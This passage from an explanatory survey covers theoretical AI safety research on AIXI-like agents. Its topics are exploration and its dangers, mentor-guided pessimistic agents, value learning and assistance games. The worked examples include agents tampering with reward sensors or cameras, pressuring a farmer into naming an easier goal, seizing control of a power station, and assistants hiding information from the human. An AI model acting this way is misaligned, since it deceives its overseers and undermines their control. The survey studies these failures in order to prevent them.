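$$\tfrac{102}{103}(0.45) + \tfrac{1}{103}(1) \approx 0.455.$$

The first action is worth 0.5 and teaches the agent nothing new, so the agent never tries the second action again. If the second action starts to give reward in cycle 200, the agent gets half the reward it could from then on. By the same calculation, any failure from cycle 10 onward is enough to make the agent stop trying the second action.

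Leike and Hutter trace the problem to discounting, which forces the agent to start collecting reward before it knows much about its environment. Its choices therefore depend heavily on its prior, and without exploration it never corrects the prior's biases, the extreme case being a dogmatic prior.

Giving up isn't always a mistake, though. A co-author of the 2020 paper wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He didn't test it, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question and might be missing something wonderful.

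### Two standards of optimality

Let $V^*_\mu(h_{<t})$ be the highest value that any policy could achieve in the true environment $\mu$ from history $h_{<t}$ onward. Lattimore and Hutter call a policy $\pi$ strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of the class,

$$V^*_\mu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t}) \to 0.$$

For environments that involve chance, this has to hold with probability 1. A policy is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over all cycles so far goes to zero. An agent that makes a serious mistake in cycles 10, 100, 1,000 and so on fails the strong standard because the mistakes never end, but it can still meet the weak one because it makes only seven of them in the first ten million cycles.

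Both standards compare the agent with the best it could do *from where it is now*. An agent that walks into a trap where the reward is 0 forever still counts as optimal, because no policy could do better from there. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge this and think it is probably unavoidable for any learner in an environment with traps.

The standards are nevertheless hard to meet. Lattimore and Hutter prove that no deterministic policy is strongly optimal in all deterministic computable environments if the discount function is computable. Suppose "up" gives a reward of 0.5 and "down" gives 0. A strongly optimal policy must eventually stop choosing "down" for long stretches. We can then build a second environment that is identical except that a long stretch of "down" after that point unlocks a reward of 1 forever. The policy never receives that reward, so it isn't optimal there. A policy that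 explores at random may never reach such a point, so the proof doesn't rule it out.

### Agents that explore enough

Simple random exploration isn't enough. Cohen and colleagues point out that an agent trying a random action with probability $1/t$ in cycle $t$ may never learn about something it can observe only at very rare moments. The agents that do meet one of the standards choose more carefully when to explore.

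Knowledge-seeking agents care about learning rather than reward, and their behaviour depends on how they measure learning. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) compares two kinds. An entropy-seeking agent looks for percepts it can't predict, while an information-seeking agent looks for percepts it expects will change its beliefs. A fair coin toss always gives 1 bit of entropy, but it gives no information if all the agent's hypotheses agree that the coin is fair, because the result changes no beliefs. In the *AIXIjs* demonstration, a tile next to the starting position produced random percepts. The entropy-seeking agents stopped exploring and watched the tile, while the information-seeking agent ignored it.

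BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore introduced in 2013, adds bursts of information-seeking to AIXI. It starts a burst whenever it expects to learn more than a threshold amount, and over time the bursts get longer and the threshold falls. If the prior has finite entropy, there is only a finite amount to learn, so the bursts become rarer. BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal, but Leike and Hutter note that it has to explore even when it believes that doing so is very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

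Thompson sampling explores because the agent sometimes draws an unlikely hypothesis and acts on it for a while. In the example with two levers, AIXI never tried the right lever if its belief in the generous program was only 1/17. With the same belief, a Thompson sampler has more than a 99 per cent chance of drawing that program at least once in 100 draws. Leike explains that this works in general because a hypothesis that predicts too much reward loses weight when the agent acts on it and earns less. Hypotheses that predict too little lose weight when the agent acts on a good hypothesis and earns more than they predicted. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) proves that the expected gap to the best value goes to zero. For cases where the agent can recover from its mistakes, it also proves that the agent's total loss compared with following the best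 policy from the start grows more slowly than time.

*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) presents an agent called Inq that meets the strong standard if its effective horizon is bounded. In each cycle, Inq explores with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn from expeditions of different lengths. As this probability approaches zero, Inq has little left to learn from even the most informative expedition, so its forecasts must be nearly right for every policy.

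### Why exploring enough is fatal

Cohen and colleagues prove that this much exploration is dangerous. If an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, then with probability 1, any event $E$ either happens or becomes inaccessible. The theorem's one condition, the No Heaven Assumption, is that the agent's value in the true environment never gets arbitrarily close to 1.

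An event stays accessible if the agent keeps returning to a recognisable situation in which a fixed routine of $k$ actions would cause the event with probability at least $\varepsilon$. For weakly optimal agents, the theorem covers an event only if this situation occurs in a positive fraction of all cycles.

Let $E$ be the agent's destruction. If the agent is never destroyed, it must at some point lose the ability to destroy itself, which Cohen and colleagues call incapacitation. They compare this to a psychiatric hospital, where a patient could use even a pen to destroy themselves. A capable agent in the real world would have to lose many ordinary abilities before it could no longer seriously harm itself.

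The proof shows that a strongly optimal agent has to try everything infinitely often. Suppose an agent has carried out a dangerous routine five times and never does so again, although it keeps having the opportunity. Consider an environment that is identical to the true one until the agent carries out the routine a sixth time, and then gives a reward of 1 forever. This environment is computable and fits everything the agent will ever see. The agent could get a value of 1 there by completing the routine, but the No Heaven Assumption keeps its actual value below that. Because the gap never closes, the agent isn't strongly optimal. A strongly optimal agent must therefore repeat the routine without end. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of destroying it, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is 0.7 per cent.

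The theorem doesn't specify how long this takes, and it could be far longer than anyone would run the agent. It also applies to harm to others. If $E$ is the permanent ruin of the farmer's field, the agent will either ruin the field or become unable to, even if it expects no reward from doing so. Cohen and colleagues add that the known asymptotically optimal agents try everything whether or not the No Heaven Assumption holds.

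In the discussion of *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen's post about the result, a commenter objects that real agents don't need to do well in every possible universe. The commenter argues that we know the laws of physics won't change tomorrow, so we can get good results without trying everything. Cohen replies that we are only *pretty sure* of this, and that more ordinary uncertainty still forces a choice between giving up knowledge and risking destruction. The commenter has a point, since the proof depends on the agent taking seriously an environment where a routine fails five times and then suddenly starts to earn reward. But narrowing the agent's set of hypotheses doesn't remove the trade-off for dangers it is still unsure about.

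Another commenter asks why Cohen doesn't recommend a Bayes-optimal agent such as AIXI. Cohen answers that such an agent balances learning and safety better than an asymptotically optimal one, but that the balance depends on the prior and isn't guaranteed to be right. In his view, "exploration isn't safe", so a person or some other trusted party should explore for the agent.

### Letting a mentor explore

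Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee for this purpose. It plans like AIXI but sometimes lets a mentor choose the action, more often when it expects to learn a lot from deferring. They prove that the probability of deferring goes to zero and that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor would from the same position.

Mentee's test environment was a 10 by 10 grid with walls, traps and dispensers that gave a reward of 1 about 75 per cent of the time. Each cell had a 20 per cent chance of containing a trap, which gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee did better on average than BayesExp, Thompson sampling, Inq and its own mentor. It deferred in about 7 per cent of cycles. This is a small test with a mentor who never makes a fatal mistake, but it shows that a mentor who avoids traps doesn't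 also need to be good at collecting rewards.

However, only Mentee's exploration is safe. When it chooses its own actions, it relies on the average of its beliefs, and it may enter a trap because it has generalised wrongly. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) also change how the agent chooses its own actions.

### Planning for the worst plausible case

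Their pessimistic agent has a parameter $\beta$ between 0 and 1 that sets how cautious it is. In each cycle, it does the following:

1. It ranks its hypotheses about the environment by their current probability and takes them from the top until their total exceeds $\beta$. These form the plausible set $\mathcal{M}^\beta_t$.
2. For each policy, it finds the lowest value under any hypothesis in the set, and then picks the policy for which this lowest value is highest:
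$$\pi^\beta = \arg\max_\pi \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^\beta_t} V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t}).$$
3. It draws one hypothesis about the environment and one about the mentor's policy from its beliefs, and calculates what the mentor would earn if both were true. It defers if this exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive number. It also defers if its worst-case value is 0.

Suppose the agent on the river can keep pumping or open an old sluice gate. It has three hypotheses about the dam, and the table shows the value of each action if the agent sticks with it.

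| Hypothesis | Probability | Keep pumping | Open the sluice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dam is sound | 0.70 | 0.6 | 1 |
| The dam leaks a little | 0.20 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| The dam bursts, and reward is 0 forever | 0.10 | 0.6 | 0 |
| **Average** | | 0.6 | 0.86 |
| **Worst case at $\beta = 0.85$** | | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| **Worst case at $\beta = 0.95$** | | 0.6 | 0 |

AIXI opens the sluice because it uses the average. At $\beta = 0.85$, the first two hypotheses are enough to exceed the threshold, so the pessimistic agent opens it too. At $\beta = 0.95$, the plausible set includes the burst dam, so the agent keeps pumping.

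The agent can't learn anything about the sluice from pumping, but the mentor may help. Suppose the agent thinks there is an even chance that the mentor would always open the sluice, and otherwise expects the mentor to keep pumping. If the random number in step 3 is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, the probability of deferring is

$$0.5\left(0.70 \times \frac{1-0.6}{2} + 0.20 \times \frac{0.8-0.6}{2}\right) = 0.08.$$

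If the mentor opens the sluice and the reward is 1, this refutes the other two hypotheses, and from then on the agent opens the sluice without asking. If the mentor keeps pumping, the agent concludes that this mentor doesn't open sluices, so it stops asking and pumps forever.

Cohen and Hutter prove that both outcomes reflect a general pattern. With probability 1, the agent's value ends up at least as high as the mentor's, measured from the same history, and the probability of deferring goes to zero. The proof works because every hypothesis that keeps some weight eventually makes correct predictions about what the agent actually does, so the worst plausible case for the agent's own policy approaches the truth.

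The agent can also outperform its mentor. In one example, the mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, and heads gives a reward of 1 while tails gives 0.5. However high $\beta$ is, the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run.

### Avoiding what has never happened

The main safety result is that, as $\beta$ approaches 1, the probability that the agent ever causes a given event $E$ for the first time approaches 0, though the mentor might still do so.

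The proof uses a hypothesis $\mu_E$ that is the same as the true environment $\mu$ until $E$ happens, after which the reward is 0 forever. Until then, both make the same predictions, so the ratio of their weights stays at its initial value $c_E$. The trick resembles the one behind the dogmatic prior, where the agent also never refutes a punishment that it avoids. As long as $\mu_E$ is in the plausible set, any plan that causes $E$ right away has a worst-case value of 0. The agent then picks another plan, or defers to the mentor if every plan has a worst-case value of 0. Cohen and Hutter also show that the true hypothesis is unlikely ever to lose most of its initial weight $w(\mu)$, which gives the bound

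$$P(\text{the agent never causes } E \text{ first}) \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}.$$

The designer doesn't need to describe $E$ or even think of it. If the river has never run dry, a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't drain it, even though it still gives no weight to the farmer's goals. The same goes for seizing control of a power station. But the agent treats good and bad novelties alike, and it has less reason to avoid a harm that the mentor has already done without being punished.

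The agent has to be extremely cautious. Suppose $\mu_E$ takes 10 more bits to describe than $\mu$, so $c_E$ is about 0.001, and $w(\mu)$ is 1/2. To keep the probability of failure below 1 per cent, $\beta$ has to be about 0.999995. If $\mu_E$ takes 30 more bits instead, $1-\beta$ has to be about five in a trillion. The designer can't calculate $c_E$ for an event that nobody can describe, and so can't tell whether $\beta$ is high enough.

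An initial weight of 1/2 also requires a lot of experience. An untrained agent starts with a weight of about $2^{-1000}$ on an environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor choose all the actions for a while and using the resulting beliefs as the new prior.

They also argue, informally, that pessimism could prevent reward tampering. Suppose both the display hypothesis and the camera hypothesis are in the plausible set. Honest work is worth 0.89 under both. Covering the camera is worth 1 under the camera hypothesis but perhaps only 0.1 under the display hypothesis, so the pessimistic agent doesn't cover the camera to test the hypotheses, as AIXI would. But an accident could still provide the same evidence. If a leaf with something like a 1 on it blew in front of the lens, the resulting reward might refute the display hypothesis, and then only the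 agent's aversion to unprecedented events would discourage it from taking control of the camera.

### What the guarantees depend on

The probability of deferring goes to zero, but Cohen and Hutter give no bound on how long this takes. At a very high $\beta$, almost every plan may have a worst-case value of 0 at first, so the mentor has to choose nearly every action. They assume that the true reward never falls below some fixed positive number. This ensures that hypotheses that predict 0 are refuted often enough that any period in which every plan has a worst-case value of 0 eventually ends. Even then, the agent may never stop calling the mentor. If the probability of deferring were $1/t$ in cycle $t$, the mentor would get about 14 calls in the first million cycles and more after that.

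The safety theorem doesn't cover the mentor's own actions. If each call carries a one in a thousand chance that the mentor causes a disaster, 500 calls carry a 39 per cent chance of at least one. The performance guarantee doesn't prevent this, because after a disaster it only requires the agent to do as well as the mentor could from there. The mentor doesn't need to recognise every danger, though. Cohen and colleagues point out that a person may never stumble on a complicated and dangerous sequence of actions, but may also fail to see the danger when a machine proposes it. In such cases, a mentor is more useful than a supervisor with a veto.

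The coin example shows that the safety theorem can hold even when the agent did most of what led to an event. Suppose the event is that an observer becomes 99 per cent certain that the choices don't come from a fair coin. This almost never happens if the mentor makes every choice, but Cohen and Hutter prove that it is certain to happen with the pessimistic agent, whatever $\beta$ is. At a high $\beta$, the theorem implies that the mentor will probably make the final choice that brings the observer to 99 per cent certainty.

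**The right amount of caution.** In the dam example, the agent at $\beta = 0.95$ may pump forever for 0.6 when the sluice would probably have yielded 1. Cohen and Hutter cite Gaskett's 2003 finding that planning for the very worst case did more harm than good. They expect a less extreme agent to outperform people, because people often overlook patterns that the evidence makes 99 per cent certain. But their argument is about an agent with $\beta = 0.99$, and the safety bound can require a value thousands of times closer to 1. Nobody has shown that an agent that cautious would still be much more capable than its mentor in a complex environment.

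Pessimism also gives unlikely hypotheses more influence. At $\beta = 0.9995$, the plausible set includes every hypothesis with a probability of at least 0.1 per cent, and any one of them can rule out a plan by predicting a reward of 0. If simulators use such a hypothesis to threaten the agent unless it obeys them, an agent that averaged over hypotheses would mostly ignore the threat. The pessimistic agent takes the threat seriously, although it will call the mentor if another plausible hypothesis predicts punishment for obeying.

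**The truth among the hypotheses.** All the proofs assume that the agent gives the true environment and the mentor's true policy some initial probability. The safety theorem also requires that the agent's hypotheses include $\mu_E$. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by using all the environments that a program can simulate within certain time and memory limits, and they cover only events that a program can detect within related limits. If the river contains a second agent that is too complex for those limits, $w(\mu)$ is 0 and the bound gives no guarantee. Assuming a positive reward in every cycle also rules out true environments in which the agent can die.

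No one can run the agent on a rich set of hypotheses, either. Cohen and Hutter provide an algorithm that approximates it, but the algorithm is practical only when the hypotheses are very simple. Kosoy's 2019 work on a similar agent bounds the total loss instead of only describing the long run, but it assumes a finite set of hypotheses and an environment whose states the agent can fully observe. According to Cohen and colleagues, Kosoy's agent takes an action in a given state only after it has seen the mentor take that action there. This rule doesn't help a universal agent, which is never in the same state twice.

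## Changing what the agent values

A pessimistic agent is more careful about how it gets reward, but reward is still its only objective. Other proposals change the objective, using reward either as evidence about the right goal or as a teaching aid that the agent later stops needing. They are meant to make the agent value the farmer's harvest itself and gain nothing by controlling the gauge.

### Uncertainty about the goal

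Daniel Dewey proposed in 2011 that an agent should treat its own utility function as unknown. The agent starts with a pool of candidate functions $u$, each of which scores complete histories, and a rule $P(u \mid h)$ for how likely each one is to be right after a history $h$. As the forum discussion *Value learners and wireheading* explains, the agent updates these probabilities from its interaction history. It picks the action $a$ that maximises

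$$\sum_h P(h \mid a) \sum_u P(u \mid h)\,u(h).$$

Reward has no special place in this formula. If a reward arrives, the rule can use it as a clue, like any other observation.

Suppose the agent on the river assigns probability 2/3 to the goal of irrigating the farmer's field and 1/3 to the goal of filling the tank. Irrigating scores 0.7 if it is the right goal, because some water leaks away, and filling the tank scores 1 if it is the right goal. Pursuing the wrong goal scores 0.

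| Plan | Value if the rule believes every answer | Value if the rule ignores answers given under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Irrigate without asking | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Ask the farmer, then do what he says | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Pressure the farmer into saying "tank" | 1.00 | 0.47 |

With a good rule, the agent asks the farmer and does what he says, which AIXI would do only to get reward. The agent bullies him into naming the easier goal if the rule is naive. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) works out when some types of agent have this incentive to choose which values they learn, and gives an example of an agent that doesn't.

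Under the two rules, the agent expects to hold different beliefs later. Before the agent asks, it gives the tank a probability of 1/3. If it asks honestly, the farmer says "tank" a third of the time, so the expected probability afterwards is still 1/3. If it pressures him, the naive rule raises the probability to 1. A rule that correctly modelled every kind of influence would never allow such a shift, but the designer would have to foresee them all. Dewey's proposal leaves this to the designer, and Potapov and Rodionov complain that it gives only a general framework, with no technical details of how to achieve safety.

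### Reward as evidence

In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) tried to block the shift without listing forbidden tricks. In their model, a person with the true utility function $u^*$ sees the world's state $s$ and gives the reward $u^*(s)$. The agent receives this reward through a sensor, which is part of the state and may alter the reward.

The agent has two sets of beliefs. $B(s \mid a)$ and $B(r \mid s)$ predict the next state and the sensor's reading $r$. $C(u)$ is the prior over utility functions, and $C(r \mid s)$ is the resulting probability that the true utility of the state is $r$. An action has the value

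$$V(a) = \sum_s B(s \mid a) \sum_u u(s) \sum_r C(u \mid s,r)\,B(r \mid s).$$

Everitt and Hutter prove that, by itself, this leaves the agent behaving exactly like an ordinary reward-seeker. The agent takes a reading of $r$ as proof that the state is worth $r$, so it keeps only the utility functions with $u(s) = r$, and their average is $r$.

The remedy is to constrain the agent to actions for which $B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s)$ for every reading $r$ and every state $s$ that the action might lead to. The readings the agent expects in a state must match what it believes about the state's true worth.

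In one chess example, the agent can reach a neutral position or lose. One candidate utility function has a probability of 2/3 and gives losing a utility of −1. The other has a probability of 1/3 and gives losing +1, as if the object of the game were to lose. Both give the neutral position 0.

| Action | Value without the constraint | Value with the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the neutral position, honest sensor | 0 | 0 |
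| Lose, honest sensor | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| Lose, sensor fixed at 1 | 1 | Not allowed |

Without the constraint, the agent loses on purpose and rigs the sensor to read 1, because it would treat a reading of 1 in a lost position as proof that losing was the goal. The constraint forbids this because the agent is certain that the sensor will read 1 but assigns a probability of only 1/3 to the lost position being worth 1.

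For the allowed actions, $B$ and $C$ cancel and the value becomes

$$V(a) = \sum_{s,u} B(s \mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s).$$

The reading no longer appears in the agent's calculation, so the agent has no incentive to control it. The agent can still learn from the reading it gets, just as you learn about the milk by looking in the fridge, not by deciding to look.

Everitt and Hutter also ran a small test with 20 states, each combining one of five situations with one of four sensors. One sensor was accurate, one reversed the sign of the reward, one always read −3, and one always read 3. The ordinary reward-seeker always chose a state where the sensor read 3. The constrained agent recovered the prior over ten utility functions to high precision, and under most settings the constraint allowed it to choose only states with the accurate sensor.

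The agent needs a prior $C$ that agrees with $B$ wherever the sensor is honest. Everitt and Hutter suggest calculating it from a few states that the designer knows to be honest. The designer needs at least as many of these states as the number of utility functions divided by the number of possible rewards, and in the test two well-chosen states were enough. But there are infinitely many computable utility functions, so this method doesn't extend directly to a universal agent. Everitt and Hutter hope that two universal priors, one over environments and one over utility functions, might be consistent enough, but they haven't shown it.

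A universal prior gives some probability to almost anything, including the sensor breaking during any action the agent could take. A strict version of the constraint might therefore forbid every action. Everitt and Hutter ask whether a looser version, which has to hold only on average over states, would work.

The theorem also covers only one action and one reward. It rules out an incentive to tamper, but the agent could still break its sensor by accident. In the neutral position, for example, the constraint allows a sensor that always reads 0. The pool of candidates may also include a function that assigns high value to high readings themselves. No reading can be evidence against that function, so its prior weight has to be small.

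### Utility defined on a model of the world

Both proposals need utility functions that refer to things in the world. AIXI's hypotheses are arbitrary programs, and no part of them is labeled "tank" or "farmer". In *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (2012), Hibbard proposed learning one model of the world and defining utility on the model's internal states.

His agent picks the single program that best explains its history $h_0$:

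$$\lambda(h_0) = \arg\max_q P(h_0 \mid q)\,4^{-|q|}.$$

The programs may make random choices but have limited memory. A computer can in principle find the best one because the search is finite. A program that lists the history always fits it, and if that list takes $n$ bits, no program longer than $n$ bits can score higher.

If utility depends on the water level in the agent's model, covering the gauge doesn't raise utility, and the agent loses information that would help it keep the tank full. Hibbard notes that this reason to keep observing applies only when the environment involves chance. In a deterministic world that it has already learned, the agent can predict the water level without looking.

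Hibbard wanted a powerful agent's utility function to reflect human values, but people can't write those values down accurately. A machine needs to be powerful to learn them, and it isn't safe to let a powerful machine act before it has learned them. He therefore separated learning from acting. The first agent only watches and reports a model of the world, while many safe, human-level AI systems talk to people and act on the first agent's behalf. A second agent then acts in the world, using that model to ask simulated people how they would rate possible futures.

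Hibbard's agent uses the values people had when its designers created it. If it asked for their future opinion instead, it could change them to make them easier to please. It counts only the people on a list from the time of its creation, because otherwise it could create new people who were easily satisfied.

The agent maximises the average of $f(x)$ over everyone on the list, where $x$ is a person's rating between 0 and 1 and $f$ rises more steeply at low ratings. With $f(x) = x(3-x)/2$, for example, raising someone from 0.1 to 0.2 counts about twice as much as raising someone from 0.8 to 0.9. This favours the worst off, but the agent will still harm one person if the others gain enough. Suppose 100 people, including a farmer, are at 0.5, and draining the farmer's field would lower him to 0 and raise the other 99 to 0.51. The loss is 0.625 and the gains add up to about 0.985, so the agent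 drains the field.

Hibbard argues that the agent will not cause human extinction, because every sane person would rate extinction close to the minimum. But an agent that maximises an average may still accept a small risk of it. Hibbard offers no proof that the design avoids all unintended behaviour, and he admits that the simulated people only look at a future and don't live in it. They explore it only briefly, so the agent has a reason to produce futures that look good at first. The plan also assumes that safe, human-level AI systems already exist.

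Hibbard's companion paper, *Decision Support for Safe AI Design*, suggests testing a utility function in a simulation first. The simulated agent gets no utility after a fixed end date, and designers look at the results only once the simulation has finished. By then the agent should have no reason to bribe them. Hibbard doesn't claim to have resolved all the risks.

### Values that outlast the reward

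Potapov and Rodionov reject the split between learning and acting, because people with unknown values will keep being born and the agent's model will never be finished. They also think an "infant" agent doesn't need perfect safety, because it can't pursue a dangerous goal until its model is good enough to express one. They want the agent's values to mature together with its knowledge and abilities.

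In their design, reward only serves to start this process. The agent looks for a program $S$, called a representation, that captures what its experiences have in common. A short description $q_i$ then covers what is particular to each piece of experience $f_i$, so that $U(Sq_i) = f_i$. The best representation minimizes the combined length of $S$ and all the descriptions. For a camera on the riverbank, $S$ might contain the general appearance of the river and the tank, while $q_i$ records how full the tank is in one picture.

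These descriptions serve as states. The agent learns the value of each state from early rewards, then fixes those values and pursues valuable states, partly or wholly ignoring new rewards. Later it adds a higher level of representation, in which each state summarises many lower ones, and uses the fixed lower-level values to learn the values of these new states. A teacher can correct the agent by putting it in a situation it already dislikes, which Potapov and Rodionov compare to how people raise children. They concede that nobody can prove theoretically that this is safe.

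Keeping the agent's values fixed weakens its incentive to seize the reward channel later, but doesn't determine which feature of a state it learned to value. If a full tank and a high gauge reading always occurred together during training, the agent may have learned to value the reading rather than the full tank.

Potapov and Rodionov tested one part of the idea, whether learned values can persist after the rewards they were learned from stop. The test world has a starting state and 10 levels of 5 states each. The learner moves down one level at a time and then returns to the start, so a circuit takes 11 actions. Every move gives an ordinary reward between 0 and 1, chosen at random in advance. In one state on the last level, the only action also brings a social penalty of −100, so the learner has to avoid that state through its choices on earlier levels.

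The learner uses SARSA, a standard method that keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the future reward from each action in each state. After a training period, the experimenters switch off the penalty and redraw all the ordinary rewards, so the learner has to start exploring again. One version of the learner saves its old estimates as $Q'$ and adds $(1-\gamma)\gamma_m Q'(s,a)$ to each new reward, where $\gamma_m$ sets the balance between old values and new rewards. The table gives the percentage of bad states, with the average reward per action in brackets. The averages include the penalty even when the learner no longer receives it.

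| Environment | Penalty stays on | Penalty off, ordinary learner | Penalty off, learned values kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic, four actions per state | 2.1% (0.48) | 30.2% (0.0) | 2.1% (0.43) |
| Random outcomes, two actions per state | 9.2% (0.073) | 78.4% (−1.14) | 8.9% (0.076) |
| Random outcomes, more regular layout | 3.1% (0.16) | 60.0% (−0.85) | 2.1% (0.17) |

The learner that kept its values did about as well as one that the experimenters never stopped penalising. The exact percentages are hard to interpret. If 30.2 per cent of circuits ended in the bad state, with a penalty of 100 each, the penalties alone would average about −2.7 per action, and the overall average could not be 0.0. Either the percentages measure something else or the penalty had a smaller effect than stated. The ordinary learner still did far worse on both measures.

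### Adopting another agent's values

A teacher can't supply every value by hand, so Potapov and Rodionov also want the agent to take over the values of people around it. The farmer's goal is buried somewhere inside AIXI's hypotheses, so Potapov and Rodionov give those hypotheses a fixed structure:

$$\tilde q = q_{env},\ \{\tilde p^{(i)},\, xy^{(i)}_{<k}\}_{i=1}^{N}.$$

Here $\tilde p^{(i)}$ is a program for the $i$-th other agent, $xy^{(i)}_{<k}$ is what that agent has supposedly seen and done, and $q_{env}$ covers the rest of the world. With $N = 0$, this is ordinary AIXI. The structure makes hypotheses about other agents shorter and easier to learn, which Potapov and Rodionov call an ethical bias. It also helps the agent locate the farmer's values, but the agent needs a separate rule to make it adopt them. They call an agent that adopts the values of every other agent universally empathic.

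Potapov and Rodionov ran two tests in small worlds that contained a second SARSA learner. The first compared the number of bits needed to describe the history with and without a second agent in the model. The two-agent model was longer at the start because it included the other agent's rewards and a larger table of transitions. But it predicted better, and after enough cycles it needed far fewer bits in total, in both the deterministic and the random world. If including the second agent added 2,000 bits at the start and better prediction saved half a bit per cycle, the two totals would be equal after 4,000 cycles. Potapov and Rodionov didn't make the agent search for the right model, and they didn't compare that model with ones that had the second agent's values wrong.

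In the other test, the first agent tried to help without seeing the second agent's rewards, actions or state. It repeated one action in a given state for a while, counted how often it came back to that state, and then tried another action. If it came back more often after one action, it inferred that the second agent liked that action. It then maximised its own reward plus this estimate of the second agent's preferences. The first agent gave up some of its own reward, and the second earned almost as much as when the first could see its rewards directly. The second agent earned least when the first was selfish.

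These worlds are much simpler than AIXI's. The first has 51 states, and the next state depends only on the current state and action. The learner visits the same states repeatedly, so it can look up a saved value for each. AIXI never sees the same history twice, so it would need the hierarchy of representations, which the experiments didn't test. The learners also had no sensor to tamper with and no way to threaten or deceive each other. The results show that a simple agent can retain a learned aversion and pick up another simple agent's preferences, but they provide little evidence about a powerful planner that could gain from misreading those preferences.

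### Whose goals, and what are they?

Potapov and Rodionov end by asking, without answering, what should count as an agent. If a model that treats the whole universe as an agent predicts well, a universally empathic agent would adopt the universe's goals, and they don't know whether that would be safe. A river raises the same question on a smaller scale, since "the river wants to reach the sea" predicts its course rather well. A short description is evidence that a model is useful for prediction, but it doesn't show that the thing it describes has interests anyone should serve.

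Even for the farmer, the agent can't infer goals from behaviour without assuming something about mistakes. Suppose the agent is 95 per cent sure that he wants his field watered, and then sees him leave the sluice shut on three dry days. If the agent assumes that a farmer who wanted water would forget the sluice on 30 per cent of days, it now thinks there is a 66 per cent chance that he wants the field dry. If it assumes he would forget on half of all days, that chance is only 30 per cent.

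This matters for simple assistants too. Dieckow and Murena study an AI system that suggests actions a user may accept or reject. They show that suggesting only the best actions for the task can leave the user worse off than no help, because the assistant also has to predict which suggestions the user will accept and what they will do if they reject one.

It is also unclear what the agent should look for. In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala argues that no satisfactory definition of human values exists and that the usual notion of preference is not enough. He proposes that values are mental representations that encode the brain's value function. An agent using this definition would have to learn about the farmer's mind as well as his choices. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares finds open problems even when people supply labelled examples of what they value.

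Serving several people makes the problem harder. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, point out that impossibility theorems from voting theory apply to a machine that serves many people, and that these people may misrepresent what they want. Suppose the agent maximises the sum of two people's ratings. The farmer rates plan A at 0.6 and plan B at 0.3, while a mill owner rates them at 0.5 and 0.9, so B wins by 1.2 to 1.1. If the farmer claims that B is worth only 0.1 to him, A wins by 1.1 to 1.0.

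Fickinger and colleagues study a game where people show their preferences by making real choices before the machine acts. To mislead the machine, people would have to choose something worse for themselves, so they have less incentive to do it. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues from impossibility theorems in ethics that a general AI system should not have a utility function at all.

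### Assistance games

*AssistanceZero* (2025) defines an assistance game, also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, as a game in which a human and an assistant act in the same environment and share one reward function. The human knows the function's parameters $\theta$, while the assistant has to infer them. The human's policy $\pi_H(a \mid s, \theta)$ gives the probability of each action $a$ in state $s$ given $\theta$, so every action is evidence about $\theta$.

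The true $\theta$ determines both players' scores, whatever the assistant believes about it. *AssistanceZero* argues that this removes the incentive to deceive people for better feedback and gives the assistant a reason to ask when it is unsure. The human also has a reason to teach. To make his goal obvious, the farmer might open a channel to his field wider than he needs to. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) identifies the tension between useful and informative actions as the core of the problem.

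Solving such games is hard. Most earlier work used about ten possible goals or fewer, while *AssistanceZero* handles about $10^{400}$. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms* gives efficient methods for learning near-optimal policies in a version of the game with repeated interaction. But *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still describes full planning as intractable at run time and looks for simpler strategies that an assistant can compute as it goes.

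An assistant that shares the human's reward won't always be open with them, either. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) studies games where neither player sees everything, and proves that an optimal assistant must sometimes interfere with what the human observes, even when the human plays optimally. This serves the shared reward, but someone who caught the assistant hiding information would find it hard to tell whether its reasons were good.

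### Do assistance games invite tampering too?

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne claimed in their 2022 paper on reward tampering that the problem also arises in assistance games. A critic summarised and disputed this claim in a comment under the launch announcement of AIXI Labs, a safety organisation that studies variants of AIXI. According to the comment, they argued that a learner may fail to learn what people value if it understands that it observes them through its own hardware. In this argument, hypotheses about utility are ranked by a rough analogy with AIXI.

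The assistant on the river might watch the farmer through a camera. His behaviour fits both the hypothesis that he wants a wet field and the hypothesis that he wants the camera to record one. If the assistant favours the second, it can put a photograph of a wet field in front of the lens instead of watering the field.

The critic has several objections:

- The argument combines a learner of unlimited ability with a very crude account of the signals that people send it, which seems a strange pair of choices.
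- People know that they see each other through eyes and nerves, and they still learn what others want.
- AIXI doesn't solve assistance games, so it isn't clear why its way of ranking hypotheses should apply.

People have similar brains and needs, which helps them guess each other's goals. A universal prior provides no such help, so the comparison with people is weaker than it looks. The objection about AIXI is partly right. Any Bayesian assistant needs *some* prior over goals, and program length is an obvious basis for one, but a result that depends on this prior doesn't show that assistance games fail in general.

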